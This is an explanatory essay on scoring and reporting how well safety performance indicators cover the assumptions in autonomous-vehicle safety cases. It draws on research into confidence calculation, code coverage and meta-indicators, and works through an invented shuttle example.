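Experts give each leaf two numbers between 0 and 1. The decision value states how far they accept the claim, with 0.5 meaning undecided, and the confidence value states how much information they have to justify that decision. Laxman and colleagues convert these into the belief, disbelief and uncertainty of Dempster-Shafer theory, which, like Subjective Logic, separates evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence:

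- belief = decision + (confidence − 1)/2
- disbelief = (confidence + 1)/2 − decision
- uncertainty = 1 − belief − disbelief

The five leaves of the construction-zone argument came out as follows:

| Leaf | Decision | Confidence | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G5 Motion planner produces references suited to avoiding collisions | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| G6 Motion planner keeps errors small and finds the best solution | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
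| G7 Steering and speed control variables are well defined | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| G8 Engineers have analysed behaviour in varying road conditions | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| G9 First detection is early enough to avoid a collision | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

(For G6, the formulas would give a negative disbelief, so the method lowers the decision value to 0.9 first.)

A domain expert then sets a threshold for tolerable uncertainty, in this case 0.2. Leaves G7, G8 and G9 exceed it. The engineers examine each for defeaters and try to answer those with more evidence. If only field data can settle a doubt, they define an SPI.

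One doubt about G7, for example, was that nobody had tested the control variables in all relevant conditions, and control model tests addressed it. Another was that the controller's output might hit its upper or lower limit. Only driving data can show this, so G7 received two SPIs. G9 received one for how often the vehicle first detects an object with too little time left before a collision, and G8 received one for how often the vehicle starts an emergency manoeuvre without having identified the scenario. Laxman and colleagues leave all four thresholds as symbols and plan to gather field data later, so the example doesn't show whether the SPIs would detect any problems.

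The method is easy to apply and gives a company an explicit reason for monitoring one leaf and not another. But adding the first two formulas shows that belief plus disbelief equals confidence. Uncertainty is therefore 1 minus confidence, and the decision value does not affect which leaves pass the threshold. The rule would not select a leaf that experts were certain was false, because its uncertainty would be zero. Presumably nobody would launch with such a leaf, but milder cases are possible. For example, G5 has three times as much disbelief as G8, and the rule does not select it.

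Uncertainty at launch is also different from the chance that a leaf will become false later. For the invented shuttle, L2 might have a confidence of 0.95 the day after a thorough survey of the district. The rule would then not select it, even though it would go out of date faster than almost any other leaf. The rule also has no term for harm. Laxman and colleagues let the expert consider criticality when setting the threshold, but a single threshold for all leaves treats a missing certificate the same as a missed pedestrian.

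### A product that shrinks with every leaf

Laxman and colleagues also carry the belief values up the tree. Because every leaf has to hold for the top claim to hold, they multiply the beliefs:

0.3 × 0.65 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.017

The top claim is that the vehicle passes through construction zones without colliding or running off the road, and its calculated belief is under 0.02. This value describes the argument before the engineers resolved any doubts, and three of the five leaves were weak. But a low value is likely even for strong arguments with many leaves. If every leaf had a belief of 0.95, the top claim would have 0.77 with five leaves and 0.08 with fifty.

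Granularity therefore affects this calculation too, although in a different direction from count coverage. If an engineer divided G8 into two leaves and the experts gave each the same 0.55, the belief in the top claim would fall from 0.017 to 0.009. It would stay the same only if the two beliefs multiplied to 0.55, for example 0.74 each, which is unlikely when experts rate leaves one at a time. A company that documented its assumptions in more detail would therefore appear less safe. Laxman and colleagues choose leaves by their individual uncertainty, so the product doesn't affect where they place SPIs.

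Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, abandoned their own product rule for general use for this reason. Assurance 2.0 is their method for writing and assessing safety cases. They concluded that multiplying confidences always gives a very low value at the top and hardly reflects the shape of the argument. For a claim that divides into separate parts, such as one part per hazard, they now use a weighted sum. In their example, one hazard alone holds 60% of the risk, a second alone holds 30%, and everything else, including both hazards together, holds 10%. With confidences of 90%, 95% and 80% in the three parts, the total is:

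0.6 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 90.5%

This has the same form as *S*, with confidence in place of detection chance.

Multiplying is still correct for steps that depend on each other. Bloomfield and Rushby use an example from *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), the claim that a developer would take a dangerous AI function offline within a week. Someone would have to detect a new kind of cyberattack within a day (48% confidence), update the safety case within five days (81%) and remove the system within one more day (56%). Each step is useful only if the one before it succeeded, so confidence in the whole chain is the product, about 22%. The same applies to monitoring. If the shuttle company's staff acted on only half of its timely alarms, the harm prevented would be half of what *S* suggests.

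### Invented weights can look precise

The most common objection to a score like *S* is that someone made up the numbers. A figure such as 0.39 looks like a measurement, and readers may trust it more than the judgements behind it. Graydon and Holloway call this the fallacy of overprecision. They reviewed twelve techniques for calculating confidence in safety arguments and found counterexamples for nine. Most of the techniques were supported by a worked example with a plausible result, and none came with strong evidence that safety analysts would get trustworthy answers.

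In one counterexample, an argument covers 21 hazards, and the evidence about one of them is strongly negative. The calculated support for the top claim falls only from 0.80 to 0.77 because the evidence about the other hazards masks the problem. When Graydon and Holloway treat nineteen of the hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or its evidence, the support drops to 0.08. They also note that every proposal that gave weights for an argument over hazards made them equal, which makes sense only if every hazard matters equally.

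*S* avoids the second problem if the risk shares are divided correctly, but masking still affects it. The shuttle company could score 0.9 with perfect metrics on every leaf except braking. Bloomfield and Rushby address masking by saying that assessors should calculate confidence only after checking that every claim in the argument is true, so a badly supported claim would stop the assessment first. This works well for confidence but not for monitoring, because a leaf without a metric may still be true at launch, so the unmonitored brakes could pass the check. A minimum for the heaviest leaves works better. For example, the company could require a detection chance of at least 0.5 for every leaf with a risk share of 5% or more. Both sets would fail, set A because of L1 and L2, and set B because of L3, L4 and L5.

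Bloomfield and Rushby also discuss an example from the same critique in which splitting a subclaim raises the average confidence. Two subclaims have confidences of 95% and 50%, which average 72.5%. If ten smaller subclaims with 95% each replace the first one, the average rises to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call the example contrived, because arguments usually divide naturally and a smaller piece of evidence would deserve less confidence. Their response relies on assessors lowering their confidences by the right amount. Dividing the first subclaim's weight among its ten parts is more reliable, because it keeps the average at 72.5% without changing any confidences.

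The judgements are not very repeatable. Graydon and Holloway describe an experiment in which 31 master's students rated the conclusions of short arguments on a five-point scale and later rated them again. A student's two ratings typically differed by 0.6 to 1.0 points, depending on the type of argument. Experienced engineers might be more consistent, but a two-digit risk share implies far more precision than that.

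Words are not necessarily safer than numbers. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the Bay of Pigs invasion, where decision makers understood the phrase "fair chance" differently. They contrast it with the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, where managers relied on numerical estimates that were far too optimistic, although engineers had serious concerns about the seals. They argue that the relationships between the numbers matter more than the values, and that assessors should vary the inputs and see what changes. The slides in *Confidence Measures*, which describe an earlier version of the method, limit the numbers to finding the weak parts of an argument, comparing arguments and assessing residual risks, and exclude them from the overall decision. *S* should be limited in the same way, because it can help a company choose between two monitoring sets but can't show that a score of 0.39 is enough.

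### Who bears the remaining risk

A total can also hide who would be harmed. Koopman and Widen (2024) make this argument in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, in response to the claim that automated vehicles are safer than human drivers on average. They ask readers to imagine automated vehicles that halve the number of road deaths but harm only children getting on or off school buses. Few people would accept such vehicles just because total deaths fell. Koopman and Widen also object to averages that excuse illegal driving. A driver who runs a red light and kills someone is guilty even if they have saved a thousand lives, and Koopman and Widen want the same standard for computers.

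*S* is a net figure in the same sense. In the invented shuttle example, suppose that slow remote operators (L4) harm only passengers who use wheelchairs and can't leave a stopped vehicle without help, and that no other leaf affects these passengers. Set B has the higher overall score, but it has no metric for L4, so it scores 0 for these passengers, while set A scores 0.9. A company that chose set B for its higher total would leave them with no protection from monitoring.

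The company can respond by calculating *S* separately for each group that could be harmed, much as ISO 26262 treats each safety goal separately, and not letting a high score for one group offset a low score for another. This requires estimates of who is harmed as well as how much, and small groups will have the least data. Legal duties need a simpler rule. If a leaf states that the shuttle obeys traffic signals, the company should monitor it whatever its risk share, because Koopman and Widen are probably right that the public would not forgive a death at a red light on statistical grounds.

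### Assumptions that nobody listed

An assumption missing from the safety case has no risk share, so *S* treats the listed leaves as if they held all the risk. If unlisted assumptions account for a fraction *u* of the expected harm and none of the metrics would detect their failure, the true coverage is:

(1 − *u*) × *S*

With *u* at 30%, set A's score would fall from 0.315 to 0.22 and set B's from 0.39 to 0.27. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly multiply their weighted sum by the assessor's confidence that the parts cover everything without overlapping, so 99% confidence lowers their 90.5% to 89.6%.

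This correction affects both sets equally, so it doesn't change which is better, but it makes *S* an upper estimate unless the metrics happen to catch problems they were not designed for. Nobody can know *u* at launch, and even a company that has thought hard about its assumptions may misjudge it. The best protection is still the fleet-wide crash counter. It adds nothing to *S*, but the company should not drop it to pay for a metric that does.

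### Tiers, ranges and the break-even point

A company that doesn't trust its risk shares can instead sort the leaves into tiers by importance, without assigning numbers. Bloomfield and Rushby use tiers for the concerns that remain when a safety case is finished. Significant concerns need fixing, minor ones are tolerable alone but not in large numbers, and negligible ones are tolerable even in large numbers. For the invented shuttle, L1 and L2 could form a high tier, L3 and L4 a middle one, and the other six a low one.

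| Tier (invented example) | Leaves monitored in set A | Leaves monitored in set B |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Middle | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Low | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

This table shows where the gaps are without implying precision. It doesn't settle which set is better, because that depends on how much more the high tier matters than the others. The counts within each tier also depend on how finely the assumptions are split. If an engineer split L1 into eight leaves that each looked unimportant, all eight could end up in the low tier. To prevent this, the parts of a split leaf should inherit its tier.

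Using ranges for the inputs shows how uncertain the scores are. The least certain input is the chance that L1 becomes false in a month, which the example puts at 2%. The true value could be anywhere from 1% to 4%. As it rises across that range, set A's score falls from 0.39 to 0.23 and set B's rises from 0.34 to 0.45. The overlap between the two score ranges can mislead, because both scores depend on the same unknown value.

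A break-even analysis deals with this by asking how far an estimate would have to move before the decision changed. Let *x* be the combined risk share of L1 and L2, *a* the detection chance of set A's metrics and *b* that of set B's. Set A then scores *a*(1 − *x*) and set B scores *bx*, so set B is better if:

*x* > *a* / (*a* + *b*)

With *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.6, the break-even point is 0.9/1.5, or 60%. The example assumes 65%, so set B wins with little to spare. The margin also depends on the detection chances:

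| Detection chance in set B (set A stays at 0.9) | L1 and L2 must hold more than | Better set if they hold 65% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50% | B |
| 0.6 | 60% | B |
| 0.5 | 64% | B |
| 0.4 | 69% | A |
| 0.3 | 75% | A |

Set A becomes the better choice if L1's monthly chance of becoming false is below about 1.4%, instead of the original estimate of 2%. Nobody could tell those two values apart by judgement alone, so the company has weak grounds for preferring set B. A better estimate of L1's chance or of set B's detection chances would help the company more than calculating *S* to another decimal place.

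Other decisions leave much more room for error in the estimates. Suppose the company kept set A but replaced its four lightest metrics, L7 to L10, with one on L1. The four metrics contribute 0.08 × 0.9 = 0.072 to the score, and the L1 metric would contribute 0.24. The exchange would be worthwhile unless L1's monthly chance of becoming false were below 0.6%, less than a third of the 2% estimate.

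## Checking whether a coverage score predicts missed failures

The scores of 0.315 and 0.39 for the invented shuttle's two monitoring sets rest on estimates, and more arithmetic can't show whether they are informative. A coverage score is informative if operators with higher scores have fewer failures that no metric flagged. To test this, a researcher would record the scores of many operators, wait a year or more, and count each operator's unflagged failures. The same study could show whether risk-weighted coverage predicts these failures better than count coverage.

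No known study has checked whether either score predicts missed failures in safety-case monitoring. Such a study would be hard to do because serious failures are rare, each company divides its argument differently, and few companies would want to publish the failures they missed.

Research on chemical plants, which also use safety indicators, gives some reason to doubt that a coverage score predicts missed failures. The review *Process safety indicators, how solid is the concept?* concludes that many indicators used in industry have a questionable relation to how accidents happen. Körvers and Sonnemans (2008), in *Accidents*, analysed a large number of accidents in the process industries and found that they were preceded by recurring disruptions in daily operation, which the usual indicators did not include. Information about these disruptions was already on site, for example in maintenance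 backlogs and quality reports, but local assessors did not know that it could point to an accident. Sonnemans, Körvers and colleagues, in *Accidents, often the result of an 'uncontrolled business process'*, looked for such warning signals before 17 accidents. Because both studies start from accidents, they can reveal what the indicators missed, but not how often the same disruptions occurred without an accident.

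Software testing comes closer to the missing study, because researchers there can create thousands of faults and count how many the tests find.

### Code coverage and the faults that tests find

Code coverage is the share of a program that its tests run. It resembles count coverage because a line counts as covered once any test runs it, even if the test would still pass with the line wrong. In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) examined whether test suites (sets of tests) with higher coverage find more faults.

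The researchers used five open-source Java programs of about 80,000 to 724,000 lines, whose developers had written between 628 and 7,947 tests for each. From each program's tests they drew 1,000 random suites of 3 tests, 1,000 of 10, 1,000 of 30 and so on, up to 3,000 tests where the program had enough, for a total of 31,000 suites. A tool then made between 9,552 and 50,302 altered copies of each program, called mutants, using small code changes such as negating a condition or removing a method call. A suite detects a mutant if any test in the suite fails on it.

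Inozemtseva and Holmes measured a suite's effectiveness as the share of all mutants it detects and, separately, as the share it detects among mutants in the code it runs. The second measure shows how thoroughly the suite checks that code. For the shuttle, the nearest equivalent of the second measure is the average detection chance of the company's existing metrics.

The study compared coverage with effectiveness using Kendall's τ, which measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if the suite with higher coverage is always the more effective one, 0 if there is no relation, and −1 if the order is always reversed. At 0.5, the two rankings agree on three out of four pairs of suites.

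| Program | τ with share of all mutants detected | τ with share detected in code the suite runs |
|---|---|---|
| Apache POI (Microsoft document formats) | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Closure (JavaScript compiler) | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| HSQLDB (database) | 0.81 | −0.35 |
| JFreeChart (charts) | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Joda Time (dates and times) | 0.85 | 0.80 |

These figures are for statement coverage, the simplest kind, and ignore the size of the suites. Larger suites run more code and also find more faults, so size could explain the strong correlations that most of the figures show. When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only suites of the same size, the correlation always fell. For Joda Time it dropped to essentially zero. For Apache POI, the correlation with all mutants fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, which is still useful. In general, the correlation was moderate for the share of all mutants and low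 for the narrower measure.

HSQLDB's figure is negative because its larger suites included tests that ran a lot of code but detected few mutants in it. The shuttle company could produce the same pattern by adding easy metrics that rarely cross their thresholds. Its count coverage would rise while its average detection chance fell.

Stricter kinds of coverage did not help much. Inozemtseva and Holmes also measured the share of branches the tests take, and a stricter criterion close to the one required for the most critical aviation software. Both gave almost the same ranking of test suites as statement coverage, with τ above 0.9. Stricter rules for what counts as a metric could similarly lower every operator's percentage without changing which operators score highest.

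The paper concludes that coverage helps developers find under-tested parts of a program but should not be a quality target, because high coverage does not show that a suite is effective. It also notes that its random suites rarely reached very high coverage, the only range where some earlier studies found a relationship between coverage and effectiveness.

### Should researchers hold the number of tests constant?

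At the same conference in 2014, Gopinath, Jensen and Groce reported nearly the opposite result. Across 250 Java projects, statement coverage correlated strongly with mutant detection, and adding the number of tests to their model did not improve it. In *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set* (2020), Chen and colleagues tried to resolve the contradiction. Their team included Gopinath and Holmes, who had reported the conflicting results.

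The main objection is to drawing random suites of a fixed size. Developers don't build suites that way, and the number of tests means little, since a developer can write the same checks as one long test or ten short ones. Holding size constant can also remove part of the effect that researchers want to measure. If a developer writes tests to cover more code, the suite grows, and that growth is one of the ways aiming for coverage improves fault detection. The correlations alone can't show whether size works like this or is a separate explanation.

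Chen and colleagues also show that a correlation can look weak because the outcome is rare. If the outcome is yes or no, such as whether a suite finds one particular fault, and the score is normally distributed, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation can't exceed:

*r*max = e^(−*z*²/2) / √(2π*p*(1 − *p*))

Here *p* is the probability of a yes and *z* is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability *p*. The maximum is 0.8 when *p* is 0.5 and 0.58 when *p* is 0.1. This limit doesn't directly affect Inozemtseva and Holmes's results, because they measured shares of thousands of mutants rather than yes-or-no outcomes. But it would matter a lot for safety cases. If 1% of operators had a serious unflagged failure in a given year, the maximum would be 0.27, so even an excellent coverage score would appear to predict little.

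Chen and colleagues ran their own experiment on 231 real faults from Defects4J, a collection of documented bugs in Java programs. For each fault, they picked developer-written tests at random, keeping a test only if it ran code that the earlier ones had not, until no test added coverage. They did this 100 times per fault and compared the resulting suites with random selections of the same size. The suites chosen for coverage were more likely to detect the fault. Once coverage could rise no further, choosing tests that detected additional mutants improved fault detection again.

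Full coverage did not guarantee that a suite would detect a fault. When Chen and colleagues reduced a suite that detected a fault to a smaller one with full coverage, the smaller suite was often much less able to detect that fault. Their results therefore support using coverage to decide which test to add next, much as Inozemtseva and Holmes recommend using it to find gaps, but give less support to treating a high percentage as proof that a suite would find most faults.

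### How far the comparison holds for assumptions

Assumption monitoring has the same basic weakness, because two sets of metrics can have the same count coverage but very different chances of detecting a failure. The dispute over whether to control for size would also recur. A company with a large safety department probably has more metrics and fewer surprises, but better maintenance and training would explain some of the difference in surprises. However, comparing only companies with the same number of metrics would hide any benefit of adding more.

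In other respects, code is much easier to study than assumptions. A tool can list every statement in a program, so two people who run it get the same denominator. Nobody can list every assumption behind a shuttle service, and two engineers would split the ones they did list into different items. If code coverage, with its complete and agreed denominator, is only a moderate guide to fault detection, count coverage is unlikely to be a better one.

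Mutants have no exact counterpart in monitoring either. A computer can make 50,000 mutants and run the tests on each. The shuttle company can inject some failures, but it can't change how a whole district's pedestrians dress and walk. It also has only one monitoring set and one history, while Inozemtseva and Holmes had 1,000 test suites of each size.

Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no test can detect them. To avoid checking by hand, Inozemtseva and Holmes assumed that every mutant the developers' full suite missed was of this kind and excluded it, which removed up to 35% of the mutants for one program. The same simplification would be dangerous here, because a company that excluded every failure its metrics missed would remove the cases it needs to study.

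Chen and colleagues propose a measure that may transfer better. It is the share of tests meeting a given goal, such as running a certain line, that also detect a given fault. If two tests run the line and one detects the fault, the value is 0.5. After each failure, the shuttle company could similarly check how many of the metrics attached to the failed leaf had gone into violation. If the answer is usually none, having a metric on a leaf is weak evidence that a failure there would be detected.

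### Ratiu and colleagues' argument for the indicators

Ratiu and colleagues say the use of SPIs needs its own safety argument. Their top claim is that SPIs, as part of the company's safety management, keep the safety case valid throughout the product's life. Three claims support it: the company defines its SPIs systematically, it collects and analyses violations in time, and it responds adequately.

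Ratiu and colleagues place coverage under the claim about definition. That claim rests on three criteria, which concern lagging indicators, leading indicators and the important aspects of the safety case. UL 4600 names some of those aspects, and Ratiu and colleagues leave the list open, so companies can add to it.

They then identify eleven challenges, which are ways their own argument could fail. To detect whether a challenge has come true, they propose eight meta-SPIs, which measure how well the other indicators work.

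| Part of the argument | Challenge | What the meta-SPI detects |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | No set of SPIs is sufficient for a complex system in an open, changing world | The vehicle causes a loss, but no lower-level SPI was violated |
| Coverage | SPIs miss too many violations of their claims, leading SPIs predict too little, or the safety case is too large to cover | An SPI on a higher claim is violated, but none on a lower claim was |
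| Analysis | Leading SPIs leave too little time to respond | An SPI is violated again before staff finish analysing the last violation |
| Analysis | Staff can't find the cause quickly or precisely enough | An investigation ends without a conclusive cause |
| Analysis | Correlations and other data don't reveal changes or improve the SPIs | Violations continue, and the data offer no insight |
| Response | The response is too late or ineffective | The same SPI is violated again after the response |
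| Response | The updated SPIs are no better than the old ones | Violations on higher claims still come as a surprise |
| Response | Restricting operation is not enough | Violations continue under the restrictions |

The two coverage rows come closest to testing a coverage score. If the invented shuttle ran with set A and hit a pedestrian while all eight metrics were within bounds, that would be a loss with no lower-level violation. If nobody was hurt but emergency stops for pedestrians exceeded their threshold while the leaf metrics stayed within theirs, that would be a higher-level violation with no lower-level one. Emergency stops are much more common than collisions, so the company would usually learn about a gap from them first, provided it records them.

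Both meta-SPIs can miss gaps because they check whether any lower-level SPI was violated. If training certificates lapse most weeks, some SPI is nearly always in violation, so the meta-SPIs would almost never detect a gap. The company should therefore count only violations connected to the assumption that failed.

Ratiu and colleagues describe their set of meta-SPIs as an incomplete starting point. They had not yet validated it in use when they published in 2024, so there is no field evidence that these indicators find gaps.

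### The share of failures that a metric had flagged

The two coverage meta-SPIs record single events, but a company can turn them into a rate:

flagged-beforehand fraction = failures that a lower-level metric flagged in time / all known failures

A failure should mean any time an assumption proved false, even if nobody was hurt. Counting only crashes would make good monitoring look bad, because the company would have prevented many of the crashes that its metrics flagged.

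The list of failures also has to draw on sources other than the metrics, such as passenger complaints, police reports and mechanics' findings. Otherwise it would contain only failures that a metric had flagged. Even with these sources, the list omits failures that nobody discovers, so the fraction is probably too high.

A violation should count only if it concerned the assumption that failed and came early enough to act on. Otherwise, chance alone can produce a good result. If eight metrics are each in violation 10% of the time, independently of the failures and of each other, at least one will be in violation at about 57% of failures.

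Suppose the invented shuttle company has run with set A for several years and knows of 12 failures. The last column repeats the estimated number of serious injuries if nobody had noticed.

| Leaf that failed (invented example) | Failures | Flagged beforehand | Serious injuries per failure if nobody notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 Pedestrian detection (no metric) | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| L2 Operating area (no metric) | 3 | 0 | 0.05 |
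| L4 Remote operator | 2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| L5 Map updates | 1 | 1 | 0.02 |
| L7 Sensor cleaning | 3 | 0 | 0.01 |
| L9 Staff training | 2 | 2 | 0.005 |
| **Total** | **12** | **3** | |

The fraction is 3/12, or 25%. The exact 95% interval runs from 5% to 57%, so the result is compatible with metrics that flag one failure in ten or half of them.

### Why twelve failures are a weak test

The main obstacle is the time needed to collect enough failures. Under the invented monthly probabilities, the ten leaves together fail about 0.24 times a month, so 12 failures would take more than four years. By then the software, the district and the metrics would all have changed. Narrowing the interval to about ten percentage points either side would take roughly 72 failures, or 25 years. Even the interval from 5% to 57% is too narrow if some failures share a cause, since three nozzles blocked in one frosty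 week are closer to one independent failure than to three.

The plain fraction of failures flagged also ignores harm, so it can't be compared directly with a risk-weighted score. Under the invented estimates, set A should flag about 63% of all failures and set B only 18%, because the leaves that set A monitors fail often but their failures do little harm. A company that ranked the sets by this fraction would choose A, although B has the higher risk-weighted score.

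Weighting each failure by its harm removes this problem but makes the result less stable. The three flagged failures account for 0.03 of the 0.49 expected injuries in the table, or 6%. If a metric had also flagged the pedestrian detection failure, that one event would have raised the figure by 41 points, to 47%.

Even twelve failures can be enough to show that an estimate is badly wrong. Eight of them were on leaves with a metric, and the metrics flagged three. If every metric had a detection chance of 0.9, as the company assumed, the probability of flagging three or fewer out of eight would be less than one in a thousand. Replacing 0.9 with 3/8 lowers set A's risk-weighted score from 0.315 to 0.13. The confidence interval for 3 out of 8 is wide, from 9% to 76%, but even 76% gives a score of only 0.26.

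Large online services have enough failures to measure a similar rate precisely. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analysed hundreds of thousands of incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024. People, such as engineers and customers, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, and automated monitors reported the rest. In a comparison group of other cloud services, people reported 13.7%.

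The AI services also had less varied monitoring, with about 26 different monitors per 100 monitor-reported incidents, compared with 74 in the other services. This fits the idea that broader monitoring leaves fewer surprises, but the comparison has only two groups, which differ in other ways. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service. Monitors may also report an incident only after it has affected users, so the share of incidents they report is not the same as the share flagged beforehand.

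A company with few failures can learn more from why its metrics missed them than from how often they did. Microsoft's *Intelligent monitoring* describes a study of a year of the company's cloud incidents that identified six main reasons for missed detections. Some were gaps, such as missing signals or monitors, and others were faults in existing monitoring, such as poor alert logic or bugs in the monitors. In the shuttle's table, four of the nine unflagged failures were on leaves without a metric, and count coverage would have identified those leaves in advance. The other five were on leaves that it counted as monitored.

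## Reporting monitoring coverage to an assessor

The invented shuttle company's metrics missed five of the eight failures on leaves that set A monitors, and the two leaves with most of the risk have no metric. An assessor who receives only the 80% figure learns neither fact. The company can still report the percentage, but it should add four items.

### What to report and what to ask

1. **The count, with its rules.** "8 of 10 leaves" is better than "80%" alone. The company should state which parts of the argument it counts as leaves, what a metric needs before it counts, and which version of the safety case it used. The assessor should ask which leaves the company has added, split, merged or removed since the last report, and what the score would be on the old version.
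2. **The high-risk leaves with no metric, by name, and why.** "Nobody knows how to measure it" and "we plan to start in March" call for different responses. In both cases, the assessor should ask what protects people in the meantime.
3. **The leaves whose metric is unlikely to notice a failure.** For each one, the company should give the result of the last test or the smallest failure the metric would reliably catch. Metrics that nobody has tested belong here too. The assessor should ask when someone last made the leaf false on purpose, and whether the alarm went off.
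4. **The weighted score, as a range.** The company should name the estimates that move the score most. The assessor should ask who chose the risk shares, and whether they already knew which metrics the company had.
5. **The failures that no metric had flagged.** For each, the company should name the leaf and explain how it found out. If a company reports none after several years, its list of failures probably comes from the metrics themselves.

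The gaps come right after the count so that assessors read them together. The failures that monitoring didn't flag come last because assessors can use them to check the estimates above.

### A specimen page for set A

Here is such a page for the shuttle after several years with set A. Every detail is invented.

| Item | Entry (invented example) |
|---|---|
| Summary | Eight of ten assumptions have a metric. The other two, pedestrian detection (L1) and the operating area (L2), hold about 65% of the estimated risk. If the shuttle started missing pedestrians, no metric would show it. |
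| Count | 8 of 10 leaves (80%), safety case version 6. Leaves are all claims with direct evidence, all assumptions, and any context that events in the field could make out of date. A metric counts if it returned data in the past week and has a threshold and an owner. No changes to the leaves since version 5. |
| High-risk leaves with no metric | **L1 (40% of risk):** the vehicle keeps no record of pedestrians it overlooks, and the company has no staff to review footage. Until it does, the shuttle runs at reduced speed near crossings. **L2 (25%):** nobody has surveyed the district since launch. Monthly surveys start in March. |
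| Metrics that may miss a failure | **L4 (remote operator):** the log records when an operator accepts a call, not when she understands the scene. **L7 (sensor cleaning):** the metric reads pump pressure, which stays normal when a single nozzle clogs. **L9 (staff training):** the metric reads expiry dates and can't detect a course that nobody taught. **L3, L6, L8, L10:** no known failures and no tests yet. |
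| Weighted score | 0.13, with a range of 0.02 to 0.33. The estimate at launch was 0.315. |
| Failures no metric had flagged | 9 of 12 known failures: one on L1, three on L2, two on L4, three on L7. The company learned of them from passengers, mechanics and the town. |

The range reflects uncertainty about both the detection chance (9% to 76%) and L1's monthly chance of becoming false (1% to 4%). Its ends assume that both estimates are wrong in the same direction, which is unlikely, but even the upper end is only a third.

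The page shows that the unmonitored 20% includes the two most important leaves, and that the company also has to repair or test most of its existing metrics. A manager who reads only "80% monitored" might conclude that a fifth of the work remains.

### Floors

A floor is a minimum that every leaf in a group must meet, however well the others do. For example, a company could require every leaf in the top tier to have a tested metric. Set A fails this requirement because L1 and L2 have no tested metric.

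A floor depends only on the weakest leaf, so improving the other leaves cannot raise it. Even if the company made all eight metrics in set A perfect, the lowest detection chance in the top tier would still be zero.

Rearranging the argument doesn't help the company much either. A leaf's detection chance is the weighted average of its parts' detection chances, so if the company splits a leaf, at least one part will have a detection chance no higher than the whole leaf's. Splitting therefore can't turn a fail into a pass if the parts stay in the same tier. Merging can raise the minimum, but only if there is enough well-monitored risk to merge with the failing leaf. With a floor of 0.5, L1 would pass only if the company merged it with leaves that had a detection chance of 0.9 and held at least 50% of the risk, but the eight leaves in set A hold 35%.

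A report that describes a metric as tested also needs to give the number of injected faults and how many the metric caught. If the metric caught five out of five, its chance of detecting such faults is above 0.5 at 95% confidence. Showing that the chance is above 0.9 at the same confidence would take 29 out of 29.

A company can get around a floor by moving an awkward leaf to a lower tier or by injecting only obvious faults, so someone outside the monitoring team should assign the tiers and choose the faults. Some important leaves may have no workable metric yet, so the company needs a rule for exceptions, such as requiring a named manager to accept the gap in writing for a limited time and restrict operation until someone closes it. A floor on the top tier doesn't cover the lower ones, which is a reason to report the weighted score as well.

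### What a target does to the number

Suppose the shuttle company's managers set a target of 90% count coverage. The engineers could reach it by building a metric for L1 or L2, which would take months. They could also reach it in an afternoon without measuring anything new. They would reclassify L2 as context so that it no longer counts, which brings coverage to 8 of 9, and then split the braking leaf into two monitored parts, which brings it to 9 of 10.

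Building the easy metrics first, as in set A, is the most defensible response to a target. Splitting monitored leaves is harder to defend, but L1 would still be on the list of unmonitored leaves, where an assessor could find it. Dropping an awkward assumption does the most damage because it removes the record that the argument depends on it.

A target percentage also penalises useful work. If eight of ten assumptions are monitored, an engineer who discovers an eleventh lowers the score from 80% to 73%, and with a deadline approaching she may decide not to write it down. How often this would happen is unknown, but even honest engineers would have the incentive. If managers want a target, "a tested metric for L1 by June" is much harder to meet without improving the monitoring.

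The plain count is still worth keeping as an internal to-do list. If no bonus or launch decision depends on it, nobody gains by inflating it. The engineers can sort the unmonitored leaves by risk share, work down from the largest, and give each one a next step, such as hiring someone to review footage for L1. When somebody adds an unmonitored assumption, the percentage falls and the list gets longer, as they should.

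### How assessors judge safety cases

Companies have put considerable effort into building safety cases for autonomous vehicles, but systematic ways of evaluating them remain underdeveloped, according to Wagner's *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2026). Wagner proposes a three-stage method, which he has applied to safety cases from several developers. It includes tracing a company's argument to safety cases that others have already reviewed, such as the Open Autonomy Safety Case, and then systematically evaluating the quality of the evidence. Assessors can use the method repeatedly during development, which can help them find gaps early.

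If a company traces its argument to a reviewed reference case, an assessor would notice if the company had dropped one of the case's claims, such as the claim that the operating area stays as described. Coverage percentages would also be easier to compare between companies that use the same reference case, because their denominators would be more alike. But a general reference case can't list every local assumption, such as how pedestrians in one district dress in winter.

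Evidence needs its own stage because a diagram of the argument doesn't show how good the evidence is. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) notes that Goal Structuring Notation offers limited guidance on whether the evidence is good enough. Metrics have the same problem, since a box labelled "SPI" looks the same whether or not the indicator works.

Some of the guidance that assessors use gives less attention to monitoring after launch. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) is written partly for reviewers and safety assessors. The top claim in its model argument is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life, but the guidance covers only the work done before deployment and leaves the management of safety in operation to others. An assessor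 who follows it would examine how a company defined its operating area, but would need another source to judge whether the company would notice when the area changed.

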